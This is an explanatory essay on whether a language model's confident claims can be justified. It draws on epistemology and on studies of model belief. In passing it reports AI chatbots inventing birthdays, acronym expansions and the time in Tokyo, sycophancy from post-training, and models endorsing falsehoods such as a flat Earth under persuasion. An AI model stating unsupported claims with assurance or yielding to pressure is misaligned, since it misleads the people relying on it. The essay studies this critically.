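# When a Language Model's Confident Claims Lack Justification

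## What does a language model learn, and what is justification?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, after its developers have fitted it to an enormous body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people ask them for dates, names, definitions and citations. Most attention has gone to plausible, confidently worded falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. But an answer can also be unsupported, even when it happens to be right, because nothing in the writing the model learned from makes it likely to be true. Philosophers would say that such an answer lacks justification.

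A language model asked for the capital of France will answer Paris. Asked for an obscure person's birthday, the same model may well give a day and month in a sentence of the same form and tone. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models rarely get country capitals wrong, which all appear repeatedly in the training text. Errors are more common on one-off details such as birthdays.

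For the 2025 paper *Why language models hallucinate*, researchers asked a leading open-source model for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. Newer models may do better on this question, but the contrast with Paris doesn't depend on it. The two answers look alike even though the model has a very different basis for each.

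### What training leaves behind

A language model is a neural network, which is to say a very long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. These numbers are the weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, set out how it works. The program cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Layer after layer, the network updates each list with information from the surrounding tokens, so that "it" in a sentence about a class comes to carry information about the class. At the end the calculation yields a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary:

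$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

A language model calculates the probability that a given token comes next, given everything before it. To generate text, the program picks a token, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It can pick the most probable token every time, but chatbots often draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. That is presumably why the same question about Kalai produced three different dates.

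The network's weights start out useless for predicting text, and pretraining improves them. Developers run the network over a corpus that often contains trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code, and at each point they compare its prediction with the token that came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token. If a document continues with "Paris", the penalty is about 0.69 if the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. After enough repetitions, the network predicts text very well.

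The penalty depends on what comes next in the document, not on whether the document is right. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of its researchers' argument, points out that pretraining text has no "true" or "false" labels, only examples of fluent language to imitate.

Pretraining produces what Millière and Buckner call a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions poorly. Given a question, it may continue with four more questions, as though completing a quiz. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on selected pairs of prompts and responses, which teach it the format and conventions of conversation, and then on responses that people have ranked, to favour output that is helpful, honest and harmless. Much of a chatbot's assured, obliging voice probably comes from this stage. *A practical risk framework for large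 language model use in life science*, a 2026 guide for researchers, warns that post-training also induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever the user has suggested.

After training, what the model retains of the corpus is stored in its weights. A sentence used in pretraining makes tiny changes to a great many of these numbers, and millions of other sentences then change the same numbers. Millière and Buckner reject the view that a language model works like the machine the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981, which holds a conversation by looking up each remark in a database of all possible exchanges. Models do memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity for this is limited, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in the corpus.

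So the weights contain no list of sources. Nothing in them records that the capital of France came from these ten thousand pages and somebody's birthday from that one. A model may output a citation, and the citation may be correct, but it comes out of the same calculation as every other string of words. (Developers can also connect a model to a search engine, so that it fetches documents while it answers. That is a different situation, because the document is then there to be read.)

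None of this shows that the output is mere guesswork. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that a model does nothing but predict tokens just because developers trained it to do so. They call this the redescription fallacy. A network can get better at predicting the next word by learning grammar, arithmetic or geography, and researchers have to study the trained network to find out which of these it has learned.

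### Three things called confidence

A model's "confidence" can mean the probability the network assigns to its words, the certainty stated in the answer, or the assurance of its tone. A reader of the answer sees only the stated certainty and the tone.

The probability is a number inside the calculation. Suppose, using invented figures, that after "The capital of France is" the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97. After "Her birthday is", it might spread its probability almost evenly over the days of the year, with no date above one or two per cent. That spread is informative, and a person in the same state would say "no idea". But the program has to output something, and if it picks "3 July", the reader sees only that date and not the probabilities behind it.

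Even for someone who can see a model's internal probabilities, the probability of a sentence is a poor measure of the model's confidence in the claim. "Paris is the capital of France" and "The French capital is Paris" make the same claim and split the probability between them. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite problem in defining belief for a model, which is that most models can give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. The paper therefore compares a claim with its rivals, such as "Berlin" and "Hamburg" as the capital of Germany, and attributes belief only when one is much more probable than the others.

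A language model states its certainty in phrases such as "probably", "I'm not sure" or "90% certain". It generates these words the same way as any others, one token at a time, so a stated 90% may differ from a probability computed inside the network, and both may differ from how often such answers are true.

Tone is harder to define, and it may be what readers respond to most. An answer can be modestly worded and still sound expert without any basis. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" and got three wrong expansions. DeepSeek's answer began "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". ChatGPT said the letters can mean different things in different contexts, then offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Its hedge concerned the ambiguity of the abbreviation, and it gave no warning about the phrase it had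 invented.

### The lucky guess and the stopped clock

Most philosophical work on what justifies a claim is about people and their beliefs, so we start with ordinary cases.

William flips a coin and is confident, for no particular reason, that it will land tails. It does. His belief was true, yet hardly anyone would say that he knew the coin would land tails. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses this example to show why true belief is not enough for knowledge. Plato made a similar point in the *Theaetetus* about a jury that reaches the right verdict because a clever lawyer has persuaded it. Both cases lack what is now usually called "justification", which is whatever makes a belief well-founded rather than a guess that may happen to be true.

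The word "justified" can mislead, because a person can have a justified belief without ever having justified it to anyone. Most people have never argued that five and five make ten and would not know how to if asked, but their belief is still justified.

Adding justification to truth and belief gives the textbook definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which is almost certainly wrong. Under this definition, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and their belief is justified.

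Bertrand Russell had come close to the reason in 1948. A man looks at a stopped clock at a moment when its hands happen to show the right time. He now has a true belief about the time but doesn't know what time it is. Russell wanted only to show that true belief falls short of knowledge, as Griffin notes in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire* (2015), so he didn't need the belief to be justified. It would be justified if the clock had just come back from a repairer who swore that it was in perfect order. The man would then have good reason to trust the clock, but his belief would still be true only by accident.

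Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, used this sort of accident to argue that a justified true belief isn't always knowledge. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realising it. His belief is true, and he inferred it correctly from strong evidence. He still doesn't know it, because it is made true by the coins in his own pocket, which he never counted.

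Gettier states the two assumptions his argument rests on. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is in believing that Jones will get the job. The second is that a person who is justified in believing some premises is also justified in believing what he validly deduces from them.

Requiring that knowledge not depend on a false step would exclude Smith's case, since he reasoned from a falsehood, but it would not exclude every belief that is true by luck. For example, James is sitting in a park and sees what looks like a dog in a field. It is a robot that nobody could tell from a dog by looking, but a real dog is a few feet away, out of sight. James's belief that there is a dog in the field is true and rests on ordinary eyesight, apparently with no inference, yet he too is right by luck. Philosophers call this epistemic luck, and no account of how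 to exclude it has won general agreement.

### Having evidence and using it

Ingrid has plenty of good evidence that a certain neighbourhood is dangerous, but she ignores it. Then a black cat crosses the street in front of her, and out of superstition she comes to believe that the neighbourhood is dangerous. Suppose her belief is true. She has excellent reasons for it, but they aren't why she believes it.

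Philosophers say that Ingrid has propositional justification, meaning good enough reason to believe the thing, but lacks doxastic justification, meaning that she doesn't hold the belief in a proper way. Her belief isn't based on the good reason she has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines basing as the relation that holds between a reason and a belief when the person holds the belief for that reason. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, describes the difference as one between a justified belief and a merely justifiable one. The analogous worry for a language model is that the corpus may contain ample support for a claim, but the model may output the claim because of something else.

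Most accounts of basing require the reason to cause the belief, but not every kind of causation is enough. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga describes a man who suddenly sees Sylvia, gets flustered, drops his tea and scalds his leg. Seeing Sylvia helped to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not part of his evidence for that belief. Philosophers have not agreed on how to specify which kinds of causation are enough.

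A few philosophers doubt that causation is necessary. Keith Lehrer imagined a lawyer who believes his client is innocent only because he has faith in tarot cards. The lawyer then works out a complicated but sound proof of the client's innocence. He sees that the proof is good, but he wants so strongly to believe the murderer has been caught that it has no influence on him, and without the cards he would not believe the conclusion. Lehrer thought the proof could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, arguing that the belief is not justified if it depends on the cards alone. Goldman's verdict seems more natural, and we would say the same about Ingrid.

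Justification is harder to explain when people have forgotten their evidence. Few people remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, yet they seem obviously justified in believing it. Their justification may still come from the lesson or book that first taught them, or it may come from something they have now, such as a feeling of confidence that has been reliable in the past. Which answer is right matters for language models, because a network whose weights keep no record of sources at least superficially resembles a person who has forgotten theirs.

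### Internalism, reliabilism and defeaters

Internalists hold that justification depends wholly on what is, in some sense, inside the believer. In the version most relevant here, this means reasons the person can identify by reflection. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, for example, hold that a belief is justified when it is the attitude that best fits the person's evidence, which they take to consist of the person's own mental states. On such a view, the man with the newly repaired clock is exactly as justified as he would have been if the clock had been running, because his evidence is the same.

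Reliabilism is the best-known form of the opposing view, externalism, which allows facts outside the believer to affect whether a belief is justified. Reliabilists say that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Good eyesight in daylight is such a process, but guessing coin tosses is not, since about half the guesses are wrong. The believer need not be able to show that the process is reliable, or even have thought about it. Philosophers have disputed whether reliability is enough for justification since Goldman's classic defence of the view in 1979.

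Justification can also be lost. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) opens with an example in which you put a spoonful from a bowl marked "sugar" in your coffee and taste salt. You were justified in believing that the bowl held sugar, but after tasting the coffee you no longer are. The taste is a defeater, a piece of information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. As McGrath explains in *Undercutting Defeat*, this differs from forgetting, because you still have the original ground for the belief (the label "sugar"), but it no longer justifies the belief. There are two kinds of defeater, which Moretti and Piazza illustrate in *Defeaters in current epistemology* with a wall that looks red to you. If the painter tells you that the wall is white, you have a rebutting defeater, a reason to think your belief is false. If you notice a red light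 shining on the wall, you have an undercutting defeater. The wall may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a good reason to think so. Someone who had trusted the first birthday the model gave for Kalai would get both kinds of defeater by asking twice more. Each new date is a reason to think the first is wrong, and the disagreement among the dates is a reason to stop trusting the model on the question at all.

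### False and unjustified are different faults

A claim is false if it doesn't match the facts and unjustified if it lacks adequate support, so it can be either, both, or neither.

| | Justified | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | A traveller reads the right time off a working station clock | William's coin lands tails, as he was sure it would |
| **False** | Smith believes, on the president's word, that Jones will get the job | Ingrid, going by a black cat, believes that a safe street is dangerous |

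Guessed birthdays fall in the right-hand column, and nearly all of them in the bottom cell. OpenAI puts the chance that a guessed date is correct at 1 in 365, so a model that guessed the birthdays of 365 strangers would get about one right. A fact-checker would pass that answer, and by the usual definition it isn't a hallucination because it is true, but the model has no more justification for it than for the other 364.

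A model's answer can also be false even though its training text strongly supports it. If thousands of pages in the corpus repeat the same mistaken date, for example, the model may repeat it too. A person who had read and believed all those pages would have a justified but false belief, and so would belong in the same cell as Smith. Whether the model's output can belong there too depends on whether generated text can have justification at all.

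## Can a text generator's output be justified at all?

One answer is that the question makes a category mistake, which means applying a concept to a kind of thing it cannot apply to. On this view, only beliefs can be justified or unjustified, and a language model has no beliefs. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, bring this charge against anyone who credits a language model with human knowledge. They start from the textbook definition of knowledge as justified true belief and argue that models lack all three parts.

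They define belief as taking something to be true, and hold that only humans and some animals have the mental states this requires. Justification consists of the reasons behind a belief. A model can generate a step-by-step explanation, but they think such text shows at most how an answer came about, not whether it is correct. Their claim about truth is odder. They mean that a model doesn't evaluate truth, because its training rewards accurate prediction of text. That may keep a model from being a truth-seeker, but a sentence like "Paris is the capital of France" is true no matter what produced it.

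They coin the word "knowledgeS", with the S for "simulated", for what models have instead. It consists of statistical correlations in text that people wrote. It has no direct contact with the world, though its sources do.

The argument about belief is close to a matter of definition. Krzanowski and Lipińska say that crediting machines with belief would mean redefining the word, and they set aside rival theories of knowledge. They also concede that reliabilism could allow machines to have knowledge. A reliabilist would still require the model to have something like a belief, but not reasons it could reflect on.

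The objection also implies that "Paris" and "3 July" have the same standing, since no output would be either justified or unjustified. Krzanowski and Lipińska could distinguish them by saying that the first answer derives from sources in contact with the world and the second doesn't. But then "derives from grounded sources" would serve mostly the same purpose as "justified". They doubt that machine versions of belief and justification would solve any problem, but telling these two answers apart seems like a good candidate for a problem they would solve.

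### Assessing the output without a mind behind it

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, grants that models have no beliefs but denies that justification requires them. People use a model's output as information, so we can judge it by how well it is suited to that use. If a model states that a package will arrive on Tuesday without access to tracking data, the claim is unjustified, and we can see this without settling what goes on inside the model.

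In another of DeVilling's examples, from October 2024, a user asked a commercial chatbot for the time in Tokyo and got "3:47 PM". When the user pointed out that the chatbot had no real-time access, it apologised and withdrew the answer. If it had been 3:47 PM in Tokyo, the answer would have been right by chance, like Russell's stopped clock.

The objector could also use the clock example to reply that we call a stopped clock unreliable, not unjustified. If anything lacks justification, it is the belief of the person who relies on the clock. Perhaps, then, when a model makes up a delivery date, only the belief of the customer who trusts it is unjustified.

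This is partly right, but a chatbot, unlike a clock, produces sentences, which evidence can support or fail to support. An unsigned encyclopaedia entry can lack support even if we don't know who wrote it or whether they believed it. Support is a relation between evidence and a claim, and neither has to be in anyone's head. Basing is harder to apply to a model because it concerns people and their beliefs, so a model would need some substitute, presumably a causal one.

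All this assumes that generated sentences have meanings that can be true or false. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating models as people, discusses Grindrod's argument that they do. Grindrod applies the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory that words are about the world when they perform their function through a mapping between the words and states of affairs, and argues that models use such a mapping. The overview replies that this wouldn't show that a model has mental properties, and it finds no strong evidence that models have genuine intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things. DeVilling could accept that reply, because functional assessment requires only that the sentences be true or false.

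A weaker point in DeVilling's account is the phrase "the evidential warrant the system possesses". It is easy to apply to the package, since the system has no evidence at all. It is less clear what evidence a model has for Paris, since it can no longer consult the web pages it was trained on. DeVilling also describes the model as asserting things, but functional assessment can leave open whether it does.

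### Five definitions of knowledge for a model

Fierro and colleagues instead define belief and knowledge for models directly. They say a model believes a claim when it gives that claim high confidence relative to rival claims. They then formalise five definitions of knowledge that philosophers have proposed.

The simplest is true belief, which the philosopher Crispin Sartwell defends. It sounds too weak, because it seems to count lucky guesses. Sartwell's answer is that a guess isn't a belief, since beliefs come in systems that hang together. Fierro and colleagues turn this into a stricter notion, belief⁺. Writing $B(p)$ for "the model believes $p$":

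$$B^+(p) \iff B(p)\ \wedge\ \forall q\,[(p \Rightarrow q) \rightarrow B(q)]\ \wedge\ \neg\exists q\,[B(q) \wedge (q \Rightarrow \neg p)]$$

The model believes⁺ $p$ if it believes $p$, believes everything that follows from $p$, and believes nothing that implies $p$ is false. It knows $p$ if it believes⁺ $p$ and $p$ is true.

Justified true belief adds a justification to the ordinary notion of belief. For a model, this means that its inference to $p$ must be at least partly interpretable, so that someone can supply a rationale. As stated, this condition looks wrong, because a researcher might trace exactly how a model arrived at someone's birthday and find that the answer was a guess. The proposed test is better than the definition, since it requires either training data that unambiguously states $p$ or reasoning that derives $p$ from established claims.

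A third definition comes from virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge in terms of the knower's good intellectual character. Linda Zagzebski, one of its main defenders, describes a judge who follows a flawless procedure and convicts the wrong man on fabricated evidence. Somebody then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer. The right man goes to prison, but not because of the judge's virtue. On this definition, a model knows $p$ when $p$ is true, the model believes it, and the cause of the belief is "motivated only by truthfulness". Nobody knows how to test for that, though Fierro and colleagues suggest it would help to distinguish the mechanism a model uses to recall a fact from the one it uses to guess.

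J. L. Austin's more practical definition treats knowledge as belief that leads to correct predictions. It resembles the true-belief definition, but only relevant consequences of the proposition $p$ count, and the model only has to get them right with high probability, for example above 0.95.

The last definition draws on Timothy Williamson, who holds that knowledge is basic and can't be broken down into belief plus other ingredients. Fierro and colleagues adapt this to say that a model knows a claim when the claim is in its "knowledge bank". On the most extreme reading, a model knows whatever it outputs, including falsehoods, though Williamson himself thinks nobody can know a falsehood. A more interesting reading would need a distinct component of the network that stores what the model knows, and Fierro and colleagues were not aware of anyone having found one.

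The same answer can count as knowledge under one definition and not another. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. But it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which implies that platypuses aren't mammals, so it fails the true-belief definition. It meets the justified-true-belief definition because, when asked to explain, it correctly listed the features that make a platypus a mammal. It also meets Austin's, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always right. Failing the model under the true-belief definition seems harsh, since many zoologists would say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning it as a generalisation with exceptions, and still know that platypuses are mammals.

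### What philosophers and computer scientists think

The same paper includes a survey of 105 people. About half called themselves philosophers and 36% computer scientists. Respondents rated informal versions of the definitions from 1 to 5, with 1–2 counting as disagreement and 4–5 as agreement.

| Definition of knowledge | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
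| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |
| Knowledge bank | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |

When asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. Larger shares of both groups, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists, thought that models could know things in theory. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things, although the question didn't specify whether this meant animals such as chimpanzees or AI systems such as chatbots.

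These numbers are rough, because Fierro and colleagues recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts, and 11% of the philosophers is about six people. The survey dates from 2024, and opinions about what models know "now" may have changed since. Still, it counts against treating the category mistake as obvious, since only a third of the philosophers ruled out knowledge in language models even in theory, and most of the rest were undecided or found the question unclear.

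Both groups leaned towards definitions on which a true belief needs something more, so it matters what could play that part in a model. Fierro and colleagues list four candidates:

- attribution to training data, using methods that estimate which passages affected the output;
- stated reasoning, where the model derives the answer in steps;
- citations to sources;
- the model's own probability, provided it is calibrated, so that claims given 80% are true about 80% of the time.

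They don't choose among these candidates, which fit different ideas of justification. Attribution concerns where a claim came from, which is closest to basing. Reasoning and citations offer reasons that someone can inspect, as an internalist wants, though they may not be the model's real reasons. Calibrated probability will appeal most to a reliabilist.

### Giving up well-known facts under pressure

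Four of the five definitions require the model to believe the claim. Krzanowski and Lipińska hold that models have no beliefs, so in their view a model's claims can't meet those four. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a critique of arguments that models have no minds, points out that we can credit a model with mental states without crediting it with human ones. We say that a dog believes there is food in the bowl without supposing that its belief is just like ours. Since Krzanowski and Lipińska allow that some animals have beliefs, they can't object merely that a model's states would differ from a person's, and they need to say which difference matters.

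One difference between people and models might be stability. People don't usually stop believing the Earth is round because a stranger keeps arguing with them. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models give up such beliefs. They define a core belief as one that many other beliefs depend on, so that a person tends to keep it even when unable to answer an argument against it. They opened each conversation with one of five false claims: the Earth is flat, the Moon landing was fake, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, evolution is false, and 2 + 2 = 5.

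After the model rejected the falsehood, the researchers pressured it in four ways. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model can't really know anything, exploited its earlier concessions, and criticised its style of arguing. They offered no evidence against the fact. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement, but not if it merely admitted to being less than certain.

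They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. All sixteen gave in to at least one line of persuasion. The older models typically lasted between three and eight turns, and appeals to friendship worked on all of them. Some newer models resisted those appeals, even when the user threatened to leave, but gave in to philosophical arguments that they lacked real knowledge.

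How often this happens is unknown. Sokol and colleagues ran each model five times per fact and recorded whether it gave way at least once, so the results don't distinguish a model that failed once from one that failed every time. They also adapted their arguments to the model's replies, so the number of turns before it gave way is only a rough measure of resistance. Newer models have come out since February, and the later of the two sets tested tended to hold out longer.

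This doesn't show that the models never believed the five facts, since people also lose beliefs they once held. Sokol and colleagues claim only that the facts didn't behave as core beliefs under these conditions, and they say their argument doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs at all. They didn't test people with the same conversations.

It is also unclear whether the models changed their "minds" in any sense. Someone who says "fine, the Earth is flat" to placate a friend hasn't become a flat-Earther. The researchers discouraged pretending and excluded answers that a model marked as hypothetical, but a model could still have pretended without saying so. After GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat, it described a Sun that crosses the sky like a lamp moving across the ceiling of a huge room, which reads a lot like storytelling.

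The results also don't separate suspending judgement from endorsing the falsehood, which are very different failures. The arguments about lack of knowledge are attempted undercutting defeaters, which attack the model's grounds for thinking the Earth is round but give no reason to think it is flat. If such an argument worked, the model should suspend judgement, and declaring the Earth flat would still be a mistake. It does seem telling, though, that when the models gave way, none of them kept the fact while admitting that they couldn't answer the argument, which is what most people do when they meet a clever sceptic.

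Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found much more stability when nobody was applying pressure. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. For each case they asked 16 different questions. Some asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. They then tried to explain all the answers to a case by one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision $a_j$, the formula was

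$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are constants fitted for each question. A higher $z$ always makes "yes" more likely. If a model's answers depended mainly on how someone phrased the question, no single number would predict them.

Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ from some answers and used it to predict others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. They also had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had just generated.

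So it may be better to ascribe a belief to a model together with a particular conversation than to the weights alone. That would fit both studies, since a capable model can give consistent answers to differently worded questions and still change its position after twenty turns of argument. Smolin and Wilder admit that a sceptic could accept all their results and deny that $z$ is a belief. Even a consistent belief can be badly founded. Their cases also included the relevant information in the prompt, such as a patient's details, so they aren't direct evidence about facts recalled from training, such as a birthday.

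### "It is only patterns from the training data"

One of Sokol and colleagues' arguments against the models was that a model states a fact only because it appears in the training data. Other people make this argument too, usually to dismiss something a chatbot has said about itself. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) examines how selectively they use it.

Petruzella argues that if the objection "just patterns" discredits a chatbot's remark "I find this problem interesting", it also discredits the chatbot's statement that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066. The chatbot learned both the phrase and the date from human writing. Many people conclude from this that the remark reveals nothing about any inner state, though nobody dismisses the date for the same reason.

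Petruzella's conclusion is about consistency, so it doesn't establish that the chatbot is interested in anything or that the history it gives is sound. Someone could be consistent by dismissing both outputs, and Krzanowski and Lipińska come close to doing so. The argument works only against people who rely on chatbots for history but bring up the training data when they dislike the output.

They have a good reply, which Petruzella considers at length. The date of the battle reached the model through what Petruzella calls a "warrant-conferring pipeline". Historians studied the evidence and wrote books, other people repeated the date in textbooks and on websites, developers trained the model on that text, and the model now outputs 1066. No comparable route leads from a model's inner states, if it has any, to its remarks about them, because the training data describe what it is like to be a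 human being.

Petruzella answers that human reports of pain have no external pipeline either, and that we trust models on history mainly because we can check their answers, not because anyone has traced how they produce them. The first point matters for debates about machine consciousness, but not for whether a model's claim about someone's birthday is justified. The second is a fair description of how people behave. But a reader who checks a date in a book gets a justification from the book, and the check doesn't show what the model's answer was based on.

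The pipeline reply seems right for factual claims. Both "3 July" and 1066 came from patterns in the training data, but evidence about the battle reached the model through the text. As far as anyone can tell, evidence about Kalai's birthday did not, or not in a form the model could use. Dismissing an output as "only patterns" leaves out this difference, which is what matters for justification.

### What one can say about a single answer

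Suppose the model had given Kalai's correct birthday on a fourth attempt, by chance. Krzanowski and Lipińska would let us call the sentence true, but not call it the model's knowledge or fault the model for believing it without reason. DeVilling would let us call the answer unjustified even though it is true, because the system had no basis for it.

Under the definitions that Fierro and colleagues formalise, whether the model knew the date depends on facts about the model that its answer doesn't reveal. If its probabilities were spread across the year, it didn't believe the date and so didn't know it. If some quirk of training had made it confident of that date, the true-belief definition could count the answer as knowledge, provided that the model's other beliefs agreed with it. The justified-true-belief definition would still require a passage that gives the birthday, or sound reasoning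 that leads to it, and the virtue definition would exclude a date that came from a guessing mechanism. Austin's definition would probably exclude it too, since a model that had guessed would be likely to get Kalai's star sign wrong in a fresh conversation. Only the extreme knowledge-bank reading automatically counts the lucky date as knowledge, and it also counts the three wrong dates.

DeVilling's use of "unjustified" needs the fewest assumptions because it applies to the sentence and leaves open whether the model believes anything. In this sense, the birthday claim is unjustified if nothing in the training text or the conversation makes that date more likely than the day after it.

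## What would it be for training data to support a claim?

That standard is very low. A single forum post containing the date would give the claim some justification, because it makes that date at least slightly more likely than the next one. Support comes in degrees, and a confident claim ought to have a good deal of it.

The evidence here is the training corpus, which supports a claim if it entails the claim or makes it likely. One way to judge this is to ask how likely the claim would be for a careful reader who had read the whole corpus, remembered all of it and knew where each passage came from. The model is not such a reader, so the probability it gives to the words may be very different.

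The idea of checking a model's output against a source is older than chatbots. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), translation researchers first used "hallucination" for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the document didn't support, even if it was true. For example, if an article never mentions the mayor's age and the summary gives it correctly, the age is still a hallucination.

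Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, extend this to chatbots by replacing the document with the training data. They call an output an extrinsic hallucination when it is inconsistent with the training data, and they treat factual accuracy separately. A hallucination in this sense, unlike the usual one, can be true. Their test seems too easy to pass, though, because they accept support from any part of the data. Trillions of words probably include a page supporting most popular falsehoods, and the careful reader would weigh that page against all the others.

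### Four grades of support

Solveig Brekke, an invented person, builds church organs, is little known outside her trade, and was born on 14 March. If a model states that birthday, its training data could support the claim to four different degrees.

The support is strongest if the date appears in many sources that each got it separately, such as a newspaper interview, a guild yearbook, and a former classmate's memoir. If one of them is wrong, the others are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

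The corpus might instead give the date once, in an obituary, which is weaker support but not negligible. Most people would reasonably accept a birthday from a newspaper obituary, since the family usually supplies it. One obituary is probably better evidence than a dozen anonymous posts.

The corpus might also entail the date without stating it. According to a parish newsletter, Brekke shares a birthday with Albert Einstein, and thousands of other pages give Einstein's as 14 March. If the newsletter and those pages are right, her birthday is also 14 March.

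However, the training data doesn't support every claim it entails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) points out that Fermat's Last Theorem is logically equivalent to 0 = 0, since both are provable, yet a proof that 0 = 0 is not a proof of Fermat's theorem. If every logical consequence of the data counted as supported, a model that guessed a hard theorem would have support for it as long as the data contained the axioms. An entailed claim should therefore count as supported only if the careful reader can carry out the derivation, which takes one step for Brekke's birthday.

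The weakest support comes from a general pattern. Suppose no passage mentions Brekke's nationality, but nearly everyone in the corpus with a name like hers is Norwegian. Then she probably is too. Such patterns are almost useless for inferring her birthday, because names rarely carry information about dates. It is a separate question whether this kind of likelihood can justify an unqualified statement about one person.

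### Why counting mentions is not enough

Suppose that a typical source gives the right birthday nine times out of ten and otherwise gives a wrong date at random. Let $H$ be the claim that Brekke was born on 14 March, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two sources giving that date. By Bayes's rule, the reader should multiply the odds on $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X \wedge Y \mid H)}{P(X \wedge Y \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

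The odds that the birthday is 14 March are 1 to 364 before we read anything. The factor for $X$ is 0.9 divided by 0.1/364, or 3,276, which brings the odds to 9 to 1 in favour. If $Y$ is independent, it contributes another 3,276, and the odds rise above 29,000 to 1, because two people who get a birthday wrong separately will rarely give the same wrong day. But if $Y$ copied the date from $X$, it would give 14 March whether or not that was right, so its factor is 1. The odds then stay at 9 to 1, and further copies wouldn't change them.

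Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, makes the same point with a student who cheats on a logic exam. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another. The student then learns that Chad copied from Beth, so Chad's answer adds no support to hers. Barnett's general rule is that an opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the opinions already counted could have predicted it with certainty.

This rule also applies to sources that never copied from each other. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn judges a chicken to be female from the way it moves its head, and millions of other people judge it to be male from its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. The millions of judgments are no stronger evidence than one of them, since anyone using the strut would have given the same answer. A thousand websites that take their birthdays from one database are in a similar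 position.

*When experts disagree* (2006) argues, against Alvin Goldman, that dependent opinions can sometimes add support. Jennifer Lackey, whose objection Barnett discusses, points out that Chad might have checked Beth's answer before copying it, or at least satisfied himself that she was good at logic. This seems right, but it fits Barnett's rule, because a copier who checks might have disagreed, so the agreement wasn't certain in advance. Even with such checking, the number of pages that repeat a claim is a poor measure of its support. If a second website always reprints correct dates and catches half of the wrong ones, its factor is 2, compared with 3,276 for an independent source.

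Pretraining doesn't account for any of this. The penalty applies to every copy of a sentence, so a date on a thousand copied pages adjusts the weights a thousand times unless developers remove the duplicates. They remove many, but reworded copies are harder to catch, so one early mistake about Brekke could appear many times in the corpus. Even sources that look separate may share an origin, for example if Brekke told every reporter she was a few days younger than she was.

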